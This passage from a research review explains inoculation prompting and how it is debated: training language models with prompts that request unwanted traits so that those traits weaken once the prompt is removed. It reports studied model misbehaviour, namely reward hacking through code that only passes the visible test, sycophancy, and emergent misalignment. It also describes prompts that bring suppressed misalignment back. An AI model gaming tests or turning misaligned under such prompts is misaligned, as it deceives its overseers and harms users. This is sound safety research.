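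A repaired student may also have learned to ignore the prompt. On 16 Sokoban boards, Wang and colleagues compared the student's activations with and without the prompt while it processed the same answer. The cosine similarity was above about 0.997 at every layer, as one would expect if the prompt no longer affected the student. In the FrozenLake configuration with the larger teacher, the prompt still helped the distilled student greatly, and anchoring removed that help, reducing the win rate with the prompt from 86.5 to 70.1 percent. One could test whether a student ignores the restored prompt by changing a rule in it and seeing whether the student follows the new rule.

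### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is nearly the reverse of context distillation, because the model trains with the prompt rather than without it. Researchers take training data that shows an unwanted trait, add a prompt that requests the trait, and fine-tune the model on the result. When they remove the prompt, the model shows the trait less than if it had been trained on the same data without the prompt. Two teams published the method almost simultaneously in October 2025.

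In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the solutions to grade-school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these solutions with the system prompt "You always respond in Spanish." and then tested it on other requests with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise." The model answered in capitalized English 75 percent of the time, although none of the training answers were in English. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary Spanish 96 percent of the time. Without "Be concise." in the test prompt, the model trained with the Spanish prompt answered in capitalized English only 35 percent of the time.

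Tan and colleagues also used the method to reduce emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, the model still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. In a test of subliminal learning, they trained GPT-4.1 on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved owls. GPT-4.1 then named owls as its favorite animal about 25 percent of the time, up from about 10 percent. Adding a prompt that mentioned owls during training prevented this increase, even when the prompt said the model hated them, but a prompt about loving birds did not.

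Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data. In one test, every coding solution was a cheat that returned the answer to the visible test case, and the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test. With two of the four prompts, a Qwen model wrote more correct solutions after this training than before, perhaps because it still learned from the cheats how to use proper syntax and follow instructions. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Wording could matter a lot, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same prompt with "Respond" in place of "Behave."

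Both teams fine-tuned on fixed examples. For reinforcement learning, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation during production training reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) by 75 to 90 percent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that found inoculation only partially protected against reward hacking itself.

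### Less for the weights to learn

The leading explanation is that training changes the weights less when the prompt already produces the trait. Suppose all the training answers are in capitalized Spanish, and let q be the model's probability of answering in Spanish. For the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −ln q, the rate of change with respect to the log odds of Spanish is q − 1. If the model answers in Spanish 1 percent of the time, the rate is −0.99. If a prompt raises this to 95 percent, the rate is −0.05, so the push toward Spanish is about a twentieth as strong. The prompt contains no instruction to use capitals, so the push toward capitals remains at full strength.

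Wichers and colleagues express the idea as a formula for how much training changes a trait when the prompt is absent:

change without the prompt = k × (level in the data − level the prompt elicits before training)

The factor k measures how well the effects of training carry over from the training prompt to a neutral one. Suppose the data score 80 for brevity on a 100-point scale, the prompt already elicits 75, and k is 0.9. Training then adds only 4.5 points. If the prompt elicited 90 instead, training would lower the score by 9 points, leaving the model less brief than before training.

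To test the formula, they had GPT-4.1 mini write answers under an instruction to show two traits, then trained it on those answers under an instruction to show only the unwanted one. When the traits were playfulness and brevity, inoculating against brevity worked, and the model kept nearly all the playfulness. When the traits were empathy and playfulness, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. The formula explains this failure, because asking for playful answers also makes them more empathetic. Across 32 measurements, k was consistently close to 1.

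Other researchers have used a reinforcement learning technique called recontextualization, in which the model writes an answer under one prompt and learns from it under another. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues both cite this technique as a way to reduce reward hacking. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training data with descriptions of how the answers are evaluated, then uses a label for stronger oversight to try to get better behavior later.

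As the formula predicts, prompts that elicited more of an unwanted trait before training usually protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. This way of choosing a prompt failed in a fifth case, where a model without instruction training did not respond to any of the prompts. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the work, one of the researchers said the team originally expected the method to work by making the instructions agree with the rewarded behavior, which would keep the model obedient. The researcher now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a reward-hacking persona.

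This explanation doesn't require prompts and weights to share a mechanism. The training loss depends on the model's output, so anything that produces the trait should leave less to learn, whatever its mechanism. Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with a frozen LoRA adapter trained to show the unwanted trait, trained a second adapter alongside it, and then discarded the first. This also worked, including for a cipher that no prompt could make the model use. The frozen adapter also lowered the loss at the start of training, as the explanation predicts.

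Reducing an unwanted behavior does not necessarily teach a model the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a math test built to rule out shortcuts, models trained with inoculation prompting rarely corrected a user's false claim.

### The conditionalization objection

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) offer another explanation for part of the effect. When every training example has the same prompt, the model may learn to show the trained behavior only when that prompt is present. They call this conditionalization. Any fixed text could cause it, even text unrelated to the trait. Removing the prompt would then weaken both wanted and unwanted traits, and a researcher who measured only the unwanted trait would mistake this for selective protection.

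In terms of the formula, the objection is that k may be small. If so, the prompt would work by keeping the effects of training from carrying over to other prompts, rather than by reducing what the model has to learn.

Riché and Warncke repeated seven earlier setups, mostly with small Qwen models and a single training run per condition. Adding irrelevant training prompts, such as "Honey never spoils" or a fact about Venus's rotation, noticeably suppressed at least one trait in five of the seven setups. The original inoculation prompts reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait in six setups. In three of those six, however, the wanted trait was the narrow behavior that causes the broader misalignment, so the two traits could hardly be independent.

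One of Riché and Warncke's seven setups closely resembles the experiment in which Wichers and colleagues found k close to 1. French was the wanted trait and playfulness the unwanted one, and a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both. The results may differ partly because Riché and Warncke trained on about 10,000 examples, compared with about 1,700 in the earlier experiment. They found that the suppression from a changed prompt grew with the size of this dataset.

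They also identified a problem with prompts that request everything the data teach, such as a prompt to write insecure code when every example is insecure code. The model then has almost nothing to learn, whether wanted or unwanted. Of the two inoculation prompts in their insecure-code experiment, only the one requesting insecure code worked.

### Controls that separate the explanations

The two explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them with further controls.

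| Control | If the prompt leaves less to learn | If behavior is tied to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Train with an irrelevant prompt | The unwanted trait spreads as usual | The unwanted trait weakens |
| Measure a wanted trait that the prompt doesn't elicit | The model learns it as usual | The wanted trait weakens too |
| Reword the prompt for each example | Protection remains | Protection weakens and the wanted trait recovers |
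| Restore the training prompt at test time | The trait is little stronger than the prompt made it before training | The trait is much stronger than that |

The original papers included the first control, and their results favor the first explanation. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but mentioned no flaw in the code. It gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse than inoculation prompts. Riché and Warncke's results are more mixed. In their version of the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalize better.

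Using thousands of rewordings of the prompt usually restored at least part of the wanted trait, but often restored much of the unwanted one too. In the reward hacking experiment, rewording the prompt removed most of the protection against misalignment. This control is hard to interpret because varied wording might also make it harder for the model to learn what the prompt accounts for.

Tan and colleagues varied a prompt's meaning while keeping its text fixed. They first trained a Qwen model to speak German when told "You are Alice." and Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers under one of several prompts. The model spoke German even as Bob after training with "You are a helpful assistant.", but still spoke Spanish as Bob after training with "You are Alice." Without the first stage, training with "You are Alice." did not keep German from spreading to Bob, so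 an arbitrary fixed prompt was not enough to prevent the spread. This comparison is imperfect because a model that skipped the first stage had never learned to speak Spanish as Bob.

Restoring the training prompt also gives mixed results. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behavior than ordinary fine-tuning did. By contrast, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut misaligned answers in models with 6.9 billion parameters from about 7 percent to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent, and that it outperformed placebo prompts. Part of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which conditionalization alone can't explain.

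Both effects therefore seem real, and their relative sizes vary with the setup. Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation works well, it is mostly because of a stronger effect on the unwanted trait.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

Whichever effect dominates, the model can often still show the trait. Tan and colleagues used the system prompt "You write secure code." to bring back misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also found that inoculated models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented token, and the models often still misbehaved when the prompt was negated or the token was replaced with English synonyms. The models had learned to condition their misbehavior more on the token than on its meaning.

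*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) looked for the reason in the activations of Qwen2.5 models. Prompts brought a suppressed behavior back more strongly when their activations were closer to those from the training prompt. Similarity of activations predicted the behavior better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The study covered only two behaviors and did not alter the activations to test whether they cause the behavior. If they do, the trained behavior depends on an internal state that a prompt helps to create, much as the wolf preference depended on the word "Qwen" in Nief and colleagues' experiment.

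As with context invariance, one remedy is to train on the missing condition. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5 percent of examples that showed only the wanted trait, paired them with varied prompts that did not request the unwanted one, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. The remaining examples kept the inoculation prompt. Across six setups, the models retained more of the wanted trait on average and showed less of the unwanted one under unrelated prompts. A control with the same examples, repeated equally often but all with the inoculation prompt, did worse on both measures, so the choice of prompts accounted for part of the improvement. The unwanted trait still appeared more often under unrelated prompts than in models trained only on clean examples.
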